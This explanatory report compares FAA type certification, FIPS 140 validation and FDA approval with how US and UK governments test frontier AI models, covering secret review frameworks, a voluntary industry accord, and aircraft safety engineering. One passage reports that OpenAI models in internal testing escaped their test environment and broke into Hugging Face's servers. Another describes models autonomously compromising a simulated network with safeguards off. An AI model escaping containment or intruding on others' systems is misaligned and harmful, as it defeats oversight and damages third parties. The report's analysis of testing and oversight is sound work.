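# Government Certification as a Model for AI Testing: FAA Type Certificates, FIPS 140 Validation and FDA Approval

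## What a government certificate is and who takes part in one

A government certificate is a public statement by a state body that a product meets stated requirements. Airline passengers depend on one. They have seen no flight-test data and few of them could judge it, but they board because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its counterpart abroad has examined and approved the design. US federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, also require a civil aircraft in operation to display its airworthiness certificate at the cabin or cockpit entrance, where passengers or crew can read it. It is enough for the crew to be able to read it, and in answer to a question from 1989, the FAA confirmed that an operator may mount the certificate on the cockpit side of the door, out of the passengers' sight.

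A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. Each aircraft must conform to its approved design to get its own airworthiness certificate, as the FAA (2015) explained in an order to its staff. Thousands of people can therefore rely on a single judgement about the design, which specialists made once and recorded.

Little comparable exists for artificial intelligence. Governments run pre-deployment tests on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. These tests take place before a model's public release and usually check whether it can do dangerous things, such as carry out a cyberattack, and whether its safeguards hold. The results mostly stay in confidential reports that outsiders cannot look up. Three older US regimes show what a public alternative could look like.

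### Three regimes and their legal force

A type certificate covers the design of an aircraft, an engine or a propeller, the three things that count as a "product" in the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. An airliner without a certified design cannot get the standard airworthiness certificate it needs to carry passengers, so it has no commercial use.

FIPS 140 is a US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware, software or firmware that encrypts data and handles keys. Vendors may sell unvalidated modules, but federal agencies that need cryptography must use validated ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regards data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unprotected.

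The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs and many medical devices before sale. With rare exceptions, a company may not market a new drug without approval. Requirements for devices increase with risk. The FDA generally requires premarket approval (PMA) for a mechanical heart valve, accepts the less demanding 510(k) clearance for many catheters, and does not require prior notice for most of the simplest devices, such as tongue depressors.

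The three therefore differ considerably in legal force. The FDA controls entry to a market, the FAA controls use, and FIPS 140 binds one large customer, the federal government. A certificate for AI models could work in any of these ways, and the last would require no power over private sales.

### The four roles

In each regime, the applicant is the company that seeks a certificate for its product. The tester runs the tests or trials. The certifier, a public body in all three regimes, judges the evidence and issues the certificate. Relying parties are the people or organisations that act on the certificate without seeing all the evidence.

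| Role | FAA type certificate | FIPS 140 validation | FDA approval or clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Designer of the aircraft, engine or propeller | Vendor of the module | Maker of the drug or device |
| Tester | The applicant; the FAA may add its own tests | An accredited laboratory, which the vendor pays | The applicant, or researchers it hires |
| Certifier | FAA | Cryptographic Module Validation Program (NIST and its Canadian partner) | FDA |
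| Relying party | Airlines, passengers | Federal agencies, other buyers | Doctors, patients |

As the second row shows, the government does not do most of the testing in any of the three regimes. Under the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, an applicant for a type certificate must carry out all the inspections and tests needed to determine compliance, and must also let the FAA carry out any of its own. FDA experts evaluate laboratory, animal and human studies that manufacturers have carried out, although the FDA itself tests production lots of certain biological products. In all three regimes, the government reserves the formal judgement for itself. Frontier AI has developed almost the other way round, with government institutes that run tests but issue no formal judgement.

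Relying parties appear in the table but take no part in the procedure and see only its outcome. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) argue that relying parties need to know which kinds of checking a result is based on before they can judge its worth.

### Declarations, certificates and permissions

The standard vocabulary for this field is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the two main international standards bodies. Its central term is attestation, which means issuing a statement, following a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, in detail or in general terms. ISO/IEC adds that an attestation does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

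A statement that a product meets requirements is called a declaration when the supplier makes it. Companies issue declarations for many kinds of goods, and Carnahan and Phelps consider them generally suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties deter false claims, or where the authorities can get bad products off the market. In cryptography, a vendor may call its product FIPS 140-3 "compliant", which according to NIST means only that the vendor believes it meets the standard. A "validated" product has been tested by an accredited laboratory, and the government programme has checked the laboratory's work and issued a certificate number. A federal agency that must use validated cryptography cannot accept a vendor's claim of compliance instead.

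Hiring an outside consultant does not necessarily make a supplier's declaration stronger. ISO/IEC still counts the work as first-party, meaning the supplier's own, if the consultant acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control. By this definition, an AI developer that commissions an outside evaluation and controls what the evaluators do would still be assessing itself.

In the international vocabulary, certification is attestation by a third party, which is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. Carnahan and Phelps expect certification to inspire more confidence because the certifier must decide without commercial or financial pressure. Their example is the US government's ENERGY STAR label for efficient appliances, which relies on private certifiers.

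State approval does not fit neatly into the ISO/IEC scheme, which lists regulators that protect consumers and the public as examples of second parties, meaning those with a user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC acknowledges that it has no word for an attestation by a second party, so on a strict reading an FAA type certificate would not be a certification. Carnahan and Phelps, writing for the US government, use the term more broadly and speak of federal certification programmes. Their usage is more practical for comparing the three regimes. In this sense, a certificate is a formal attestation with a stated scope, issued by a body outside the applicant's control and available for others to look up. Type certificates, FIPS 140 validations, and FDA approvals and clearances all qualify.

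Still, the strict reading captures the fact that a regulator acts for the people who will use the product or live with its effects. Nobody expects it to be neutral between them and the maker.

Unlike a private certifier, a state can also give or refuse legal permission on its own authority. Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, defines *approval* (2013) as permission to market or use a product for stated purposes or under stated conditions, a definition it takes from the 2004 edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary. Permission may rest on an attestation, but the two are separate acts. The FDA performs both at once when it approves a drug. The FAA separates them, since the holder of a type certificate still needs an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. A FIPS 140 validation is only an attestation, and it has force because federal agencies are separately required to buy validated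 modules. A government could therefore start issuing certificates for AI models before deciding whether to forbid anything.

Two further terms, which are easy to confuse, describe how a certifier shares its work. The first, accreditation, is formal recognition that a tester is competent to run particular tests. ISO/IEC also requires the accreditor to confirm that the tester is impartial and operates consistently. Accreditation covers only the laboratory, not any product. The laboratories that test cryptographic modules are accredited, but they cannot issue a validation.

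Delegation goes further than accreditation alone, in which an official still reads the laboratory's report and decides. The certifier grants part of its own authority to private persons or firms, and the official may then see only a sample of the work or an annual summary. For example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires certification for devices with a transmitter and leaves it to private bodies that it has approved. These bodies must afterwards take samples of certified devices from suppliers or the market, check them, and report to the FCC every year, as Carnahan and Phelps describe. The FAA also delegates some of its work on aircraft designs.

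### Test reports and certificates

ISO/IEC defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. A test report records what the tester did and what happened. Carnahan and Phelps state that testing does not include an attestation, though it can provide the evidence for one.

A water pipe illustrates the difference between a test report and a certificate. A performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a method for testing a sample. The laboratory reports the pressure at which its sample burst. Somebody must then review whether the test was adequate and whether the sample resembled the pipes on sale, decide whether the evidence shows that the pipe meets the standard, and sign a statement. Only that last step produces a certificate. A laboratory may add its opinion that the pipe meets the standard, and ISO/IEC allows such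 comments in the output of testing, but an opinion in a report is not a formal decision.

Without a stated requirement, the process ends with the test report. Suppose a tester finds that an AI model completed six out of ten simulated break-ins to a computer network. The figure may be accurate and alarming, but a certifier cannot decide whether the model passes unless someone with authority has set how many break-ins are too many, and under what conditions.

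A test report records the findings even when a product falls short, while an attestation exists only if the product passes. A product may therefore be missing from a list of certificates because it failed, because its maker never applied, or because the review is still going on. NIST reduces this uncertainty a little by publishing a list of modules in process, but vendors can choose to keep their modules off it.

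### What a certificate must make clear

A relying party cannot repeat the tests, so everything it needs in order to use the certificate properly has to be in the certificate or the public record behind it. Five questions cover most of this:

1. What exactly did the certifier approve?
2. Against what requirement?
3. On whose tests?
4. Until when?
5. Where can anyone check the record?

Defining exactly what a certificate covers can be difficult. NIST's public entry for a validated module gives its version, part number or release and, where it applies, the operating environment. A firm that builds the module into a larger product may advertise that the product contains it but may not call the product itself validated, and NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. An AI model built into another company's application would raise the same difficulty. Under eCFR rules,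 an aircraft's type certificate includes the design, the operating limitations, a data sheet and the regulations against which the FAA recorded compliance. The FDA approves a drug for an intended use. It also registers factories, but warns consumers that registration is not approval of the factory or its products.

A certificate can be accurate and still miss the buyer's concern if the requirement behind it leaves that concern out. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element is no use to someone worried about the whole pot. NIST points out that FIPS 140, the standard for cryptographic modules, likewise contains no requirements about a module's supply chain. One agency's certificates can also rest on quite different tests, as the FDA's do for medical devices. For a PMA, the maker must provide valid scientific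 evidence giving reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. For 510(k) clearance, it must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully sold, a comparison whose value depends on how good the older device was.

Naming the tester lets readers take its incentives into account and gives the certifier someone to question when doubts arise. If outsiders send NIST specific technical information that casts doubt on a validated module, the programme passes it to the laboratory that tested the module. The programme can also work with the accreditor to investigate that laboratory's methods.

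How long a certificate lasts varies, even within a single agency. Under the eCFR rules, an ordinary type certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. Under the same rules, provisional type certificates, which the FAA can issue while work towards the full certificate continues, expire after 24 or 12 months, depending on the class. NIST treats outdated validations differently from those revoked for a fault. It moves a validation to a "historical" list when the certificate is more than five years old or the programme's rules have changed, and warns that the documentation may no longer reflect current guidance. Nobody may cite a revoked validation as proof of compliance.

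The answers to the first four questions depend on the fifth, because a paper certificate is easy to forge. PolitiFact reports that the FDA has warned that some companies advertise their products with fake FDA registration certificates. NIST advises buyers of cryptography to ask the vendor for a signed letter giving the certificate number and compare the vendor's information with the public entry. If the two disagree, the vendor is not offering a validated product. Anyone can check online, but the search shows active validations by default, so a buyer who suspects that a module's certificate has been revoked must select the revoked list.

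## What government testing of AI models produces today

Government specialists may have tested a US frontier model before its release, but a hospital that builds on the model has no equivalent of the certificate number that a federal buyer of encryption can look up before paying.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Commerce Department tests commercial models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the two older agreements had also been updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

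The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release and do related research. By 5 May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which testers need to find the limit of a model's abilities. If a model refuses to write attack code, testers learn little about how well it could do so. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

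NIST says this testing is meant to share information, prompt voluntary improvements to products, and give the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and international competition. These purposes serve the developer, which can fix what the testers find, and the government, which can plan. None of them requires a statement to relying parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about the tests. Those agreements also left out other frontier companies.

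CAISI published some of its work, including an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that is not among the five companies with agreements. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources of the Wall Street Journal and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

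### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on frontier models, gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and sets a 60-day deadline. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

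The agencies had to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

They also had to design a voluntary framework that developers could use in three ways. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also help the government choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before release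 to the other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

The FAA approves an aircraft design that meets its requirements for a type certificate, but reaching the NSA's threshold means only that a model is capable enough to warrant a review. Section 3 sets no standard for when a covered model is safe enough to release, and no official has to issue a decision when the 30 days end.

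Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control.

In July the Congressional Research Service listed ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for which models are covered might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

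### From export controls to a secret framework

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sent Anthropic a directive about its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. The company suspended access to both worldwide within ninety minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit. The government had never before used this export-control authority on access to an AI model. The libertarian Cato Institute recounts that the directive barred foreign nationals from the models, even those living in the United States, and that Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it saw no choice but to shut the models down.

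Mythos 5 returned first for a limited set of trusted partners. The government did not publish their names or the criteria for selecting them. On 30 June, the government lifted all the controls. Fable returned with new guardrails that limited what it could do. De Mooy (2026) observed in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that customers had received no warning and no public criteria for reinstatement.

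OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released only a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners, and said publicly that the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements. On 8 July the administration reportedly gave the go-ahead for a broad launch, and the model came out the next day.

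The framework was ready by its deadline of 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed this to Axios but would not describe the contents. Outside observers had expected to see the framework because the order had classified only the benchmark. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official's reply that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August staff reviewed the framework with a selected group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Only companies in the process would receive the details, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that US allies were also left without them.

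Some of the contents leaked the same day. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", and it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments that limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. At the briefing, they reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public form, which makes it more likely that the tested version resembles the released one.

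Opposition came from an unusual mix of groups. The 28 organisations that signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, include Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accept that the government may need to withhold some portions of the framework, but ask it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Their economic argument is that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and invite regulatory capture, in which the companies under review shape the review in their own interest. Stan (2026) reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been absent from the August briefings.

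On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis. The act entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued four agencies for a faster answer. The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed very little about the framework, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

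The government refused the narrower request on 30 October, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* made the refusal public in early November. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account of the letter and its index by the small news site Bot Mutiny. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. In another 28 records, nearly all emails, the government told AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The last is dated 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners well after GPT-5.6 had gone on general release. As of 6 November, the site had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the records.

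### Why critics call this licensing

No law or public rule in the United States requires a company to get a licence, meaning permission in advance, for an AI model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step by the administration created a licensing regime but argues that the steps add up to one. It argues that every other developer learned from the controls on Anthropic what could happen, and it cites OpenAI's limited release two weeks later as evidence. It worries most about favouritism. It suggests that, under secret rules, an administration could name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's.

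The Cato Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, describes the system in much the same way, calling it "a licensing system in disguise". It dislikes the FDA's approval process but considers it better than the present one for AI. The FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers that Congress defined, and companies can roughly predict the outcome. In the Fable case, according to Cato, the government relied on verbal evidence and there was no report of an expert-led evaluation. Outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

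The two groups propose different remedies. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Cato wants a narrow statute that covers only significant risks.

The strength of the evidence for calling this "licensing" varies by case. The directive to Anthropic was a binding order, which shows that the government can take a model off the market. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence. The company said it had acted at the government's request, and the claim that it feared the same treatment as Anthropic is an inference, though a reasonable one. Google's case looks more like ordinary cooperation. Forlini notes that the company said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

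Cato also warns that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, but its own account of the Fable case does not fit that warning well. Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had received assurances that the model was safe. If so, the company cooperated and lost access to its market anyway. It had no public document, with a stated scope and requirement, that would have obliged the government to explain what had changed.

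The go-ahead for GPT-5.6 was close to a permission but had no public attestation behind it, the reverse of a FIPS 140 validation. Such a permission helps the developer, but people relying on the model learn only that officials had stopped objecting.

### The reasons for secrecy

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the October letter, the government cited national security and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information as reasons for withholding the framework and the emails about trusted partners. It said the emails were also confidential commercial information, because officials had drawn up the lists of partners from developers' customer lists. It withheld a draft executive order, which it identified as the record on the framework's legal authority, to protect internal deliberation and legal advice.

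The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which defended the White House's silence about the framework without calling the framework classified. The exemption applies only to properly classified information.

More general arguments for secrecy apply to any government that tests AI models:

- A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker, and the government may not want rivals to learn what its own specialists can measure.
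- Testers see unreleased products. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that expects leaks can simply stay away.
- A test can lose its value once people know it. If the tasks are public, they may end up in a model's training data, and a developer can prepare its model for them. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also aim just below it.

De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, grants that some technical detail should stay classified, but proposes a public screen for AI that developers could use to judge whether to expect a review. She cites export control as a precedent. For decades the government has published thresholds, such as encryption key length in bits, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

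Several laws and proposals screen models by the amount of computation used to train them, because a developer knows that figure in advance. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and was 10²⁶ in an earlier US federal rule. De Mooy accepts that a developer can arrange its training to stay under such a threshold, and that later training that uses less computation can add abilities without crossing it. She would therefore use the threshold only to select models for closer tests, and those tests could remain secret.

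This division seems sound. The general arguments for secrecy are strong for test tasks, technical findings and customers' names, and Protect Democracy says it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The arguments are much weaker for the procedure and for the existence, length and outcome of a review. De Mooy thinks the government should never classify those last three. A list of trusted partners is a harder case because it would reveal who enjoys a privilege but could also tell a foreign intelligence service where to look for an unreleased model.

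Companies have shown that they can publish a good deal of detail. In July 2026, models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published an analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' work. The complaint contrasts these reports with the government's silence, since neither evaluators nor companies can tell whether the secret framework tests for this kind of failure.

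### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a separate agreement. It is under 400 words and has four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies promise "robust internal controls" in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and agree to keep their AI systems from hacking others in unintended ways. An independent external auditor is to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board is to evaluate the audit reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later.

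The accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them from a White House statement:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
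| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Present a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must hire them a month before the standards for the controls are due. The parties also have not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls should monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting.

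Even if every company keeps to the dates, the accord will not produce certificates. The auditor examines a company's controls, rather than a particular model, against the company's own standards and reports to its board. Whether the audit counts as independent in ISO/IEC's sense will depend on how much control the company keeps over the auditor's work. The accord could still produce useful evidence, because a future certifier would want to know whether a developer's controls work, just as it would want to know whether a factory builds what its drawings show.

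### What the UK institute publishes

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models and publishes some of its results. Its report of 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, found that both OpenAI models compromised the range without human help in every completed run. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can safely stage attacks. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on the range. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

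The institute also reported the test conditions, which readers need to weigh the result. Some made the task easier than a real attack, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Others made it harder than many tests, because the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Companies can use these facts to judge how much their own defences may soon have to withstand, but the facts wouldn't help anyone break into a network. The UK has therefore found at least one way to publish a result about dangerous cyber capabilities without revealing how to carry out the attack.

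The report is still a test report, not a certificate. The institute measured what the models could do, but it set no limit on those capabilities and did not approve the models for release. It came closest to a formal judgement when it said that the result supports the "Critical" rating for cyber risk that OpenAI had given both models. In doing so, a public body checked a developer's rating of its own product on the developer's own scale.

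### What an outsider can find out

Suppose a hospital's security officer wants to know what government review means for a model the hospital uses, and asks the five questions a certificate should answer.

*What did the government approve?* For US reviews, outsiders cannot tell, because there is no public list of covered models or outcomes. The officer could learn from the press that GPT-5.6 had received a go-ahead, but not for which version or under what conditions. The UK report names the two models and says that their safeguards were off, so its figures describe what the models can do, not how the versions on sale would respond to an attacker.

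The United States has no public standard for passing a review. The threshold for a review is classified, and the framework is withheld. Even the leaked definition leaves its main terms undefined. In the UK case, the only standard is OpenAI's own rating scale.

It is only partly clear whose tests the models are judged on. The order names the NSA's director as the official who designates covered models, and CAISI has described its evaluations in general terms. People dispute whether either is independent enough, and outsiders cannot see which tests a given model took. The UK institute ran its own tests and publicly identified them as its own.

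The order limits the government's early access to 30 days but does not say how long a finding stays valid or whether an updated model needs a new review. De Mooy adds that the GPT-5.6 case left it unclear when the access period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends. She would let the model's release proceed unless the government invokes a defined legal power and gives its reasons. The UK report is dated and names the models, so readers can at least tell when it is out of date.

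The UK institute chooses which reports to publish, so nothing can be inferred about a model from the absence of a report. The United States has no public register. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The public record of how the government handled GPT-5.6 consists of OpenAI's announcements, press reports based on unnamed sources and the filings in a lawsuit.

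## How an aircraft design gets a type certificate

Boeing applied for approval of the 737-8, sold as the 737 MAX 8, on 27 January 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2016) records that Boeing applied to amend the type certificate that already covered the older 737s. FAA staff follow the same basic process for amendments as for new designs, under an order called *Type Certification* (2023). Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations sets the legal procedure, and Part 25 sets the safety standards for airliners.

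### The application and the rules that apply

Anyone may apply for a type certificate. For an aircraft, the applicant submits a form, a three-view drawing, basic data and a certification plan, which sets out how it will show that the design meets the rules. On a complex project, much of the plan may still be missing when the applicant applies. However, the FAA tells its staff to reject an application if the plan suggests that the applicant has not understood the size of the job.

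The FAA then sets the certification basis, which is the list of rules, in specific versions, that the design must meet. Under eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, these are normally the versions in force on the day of the application. An application is valid for five years for an airliner and three for most other products, unless the FAA agrees to a longer period at the start.

Applicants work to a fixed set of rules, and the time limit keeps those rules from becoming too old. An applicant that runs out of time can apply again under the current rules or ask for an extension. With an extension, it chooses a new reference date, which for an airliner can be at most five years before the FAA issues the certificate. For example, a company that applied in January 2020 and expected its certificate in June 2027 would have to meet the rules in force in June 2022 or later.

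Once the FAA and the applicant have agreed on the certification basis, the FAA does not apply new policy to the project unless it needs to address an unsafe feature that it has already ordered other projects to correct. The FAA gives amended designs more leeway to meet older rules. According to another FAA notice (2016), the agency could agree to earlier versions of some requirements for the 737-8, and the rules listed in the existing 737 certificate began with Part 25 as it stood in February 1965.

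### When the rules do not fit the design

The FAA can write special conditions, which are extra rules for a particular project, only when a design has a "novel or unusual" feature that the existing standards do not cover adequately. The conditions must aim for the level of safety that those standards already provide. The FAA does not allow staff to use them to raise the standard for ordinary features.

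The FAA normally publishes proposed special conditions for public comment. It made the 737-8's special conditions on rolling manoeuvres effective on publication, without first waiting for comments, because the public had already had several chances to comment on conditions with the same substance and had raised no significant issues. The FAA still invited comments and said it might change the conditions in response.

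Special conditions can later become general rules. In the 1980s, small aircraft with main structures made of composite materials needed special conditions. By 1993 the FAA had enough experience to cover composites in its ordinary standards instead. Special conditions may be the most useful part of the procedure for anyone designing an AI certificate, because the certifier can set requirements for a new technology before a general standard exists but must still publish them.

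Two other adjustments favour the applicant. If a design does not meet the letter of a rule but has other features that make up for it, the FAA can find an "equivalent level of safety". It makes this finding without public comment, but the memorandum explaining it is public. An exemption releases the applicant from a rule altogether. The applicant must petition for one, the public can comment, and the FAA must consider whether it would benefit the public as a whole.

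### Planning the evidence

The certification plan must be complete before the main testing begins. It must list each applicable rule and how the applicant will show compliance with it, whether by ground test, flight test, inspection, analysis or comparison with an already approved design. It also names the test articles, the documents the applicant will submit and the people who will approve data on the FAA's behalf. The FAA must be able to conclude that the evidence would show compliance if the plan succeeded.

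Applicants have much freedom in choosing their methods. The FAA keeps no list of approved computer codes or formulas because it approves the data rather than the technique. Even when a technique is well established, the applicant must show that the results are valid. The FAA's advisory circulars describe acceptable ways to comply, but applicants can propose others, according to the draft of the agency's *System Design and Analysis* (2022).

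A 2020 law also requires applicants for new and amended airliner certificates to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA gave its staff interim policy on this requirement in *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2023).

### One failure in a billion hours

Section 25.1309 of the regulations is the central safety requirement for an airliner's systems. It requires failures to be rarer the more harm they would do. The FAA's rule for small aircraft, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, describes this as an "inverse relationship" between probability and severity. In August 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria across an airliner's systems, including its flight controls and engines.

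The regulation uses phrases such as "extremely improbable", and the FAA's guidance attaches numbers to them. The last column of the table shows, for each severity of failure, how strictly a company must develop software whose errors could cause it.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A |
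| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or inconvenience to passengers | No limit in the rule | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure, which *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article, traces to the FAA's circular, originally came from accident statistics. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore took one in ten million hours as the limit for all such failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

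10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit therefore applies to each catastrophic failure separately. An aircraft with many more possible catastrophic failures could meet the limit for each one and still be less safe overall than the regulators intended.

Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by flying test aircraft, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Suppose an instrument and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours on average, and losing both would be catastrophic. If the backup can fail without anyone noticing and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, it will be out of order about 0.5% of the time. The chance of losing the main instrument in any hour while the backup is dead is then about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is fifty times too high. Checking the backup every 20 hours would reduce this to 10⁻⁹. Some maintenance checks that result from certification are therefore operating limitations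 and part of the type certificate, as the FAA explains.

The calculation assumes that the two instruments fail independently. If they share a power supply, one fault could disable both. A low probability is therefore not enough. The aircraft wiring rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *System safety*, requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and that no single failure can cause one. Section 25.1309 sets the same two conditions.

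### Software and machine learning

Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements or code, not because it wears out, and it will fail in the same way whenever the same circumstances recur. A failure rate per hour therefore means little for software, and the aviation industry does not try to calculate one.

For software, the FAA accepts a standard called DO-178C as a means of compliance. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software error could have on the aircraft, which determines the software's level, from A to E. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. The developer must, for example, trace requirements to code and tests, control changes and keep records. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check more of the work.

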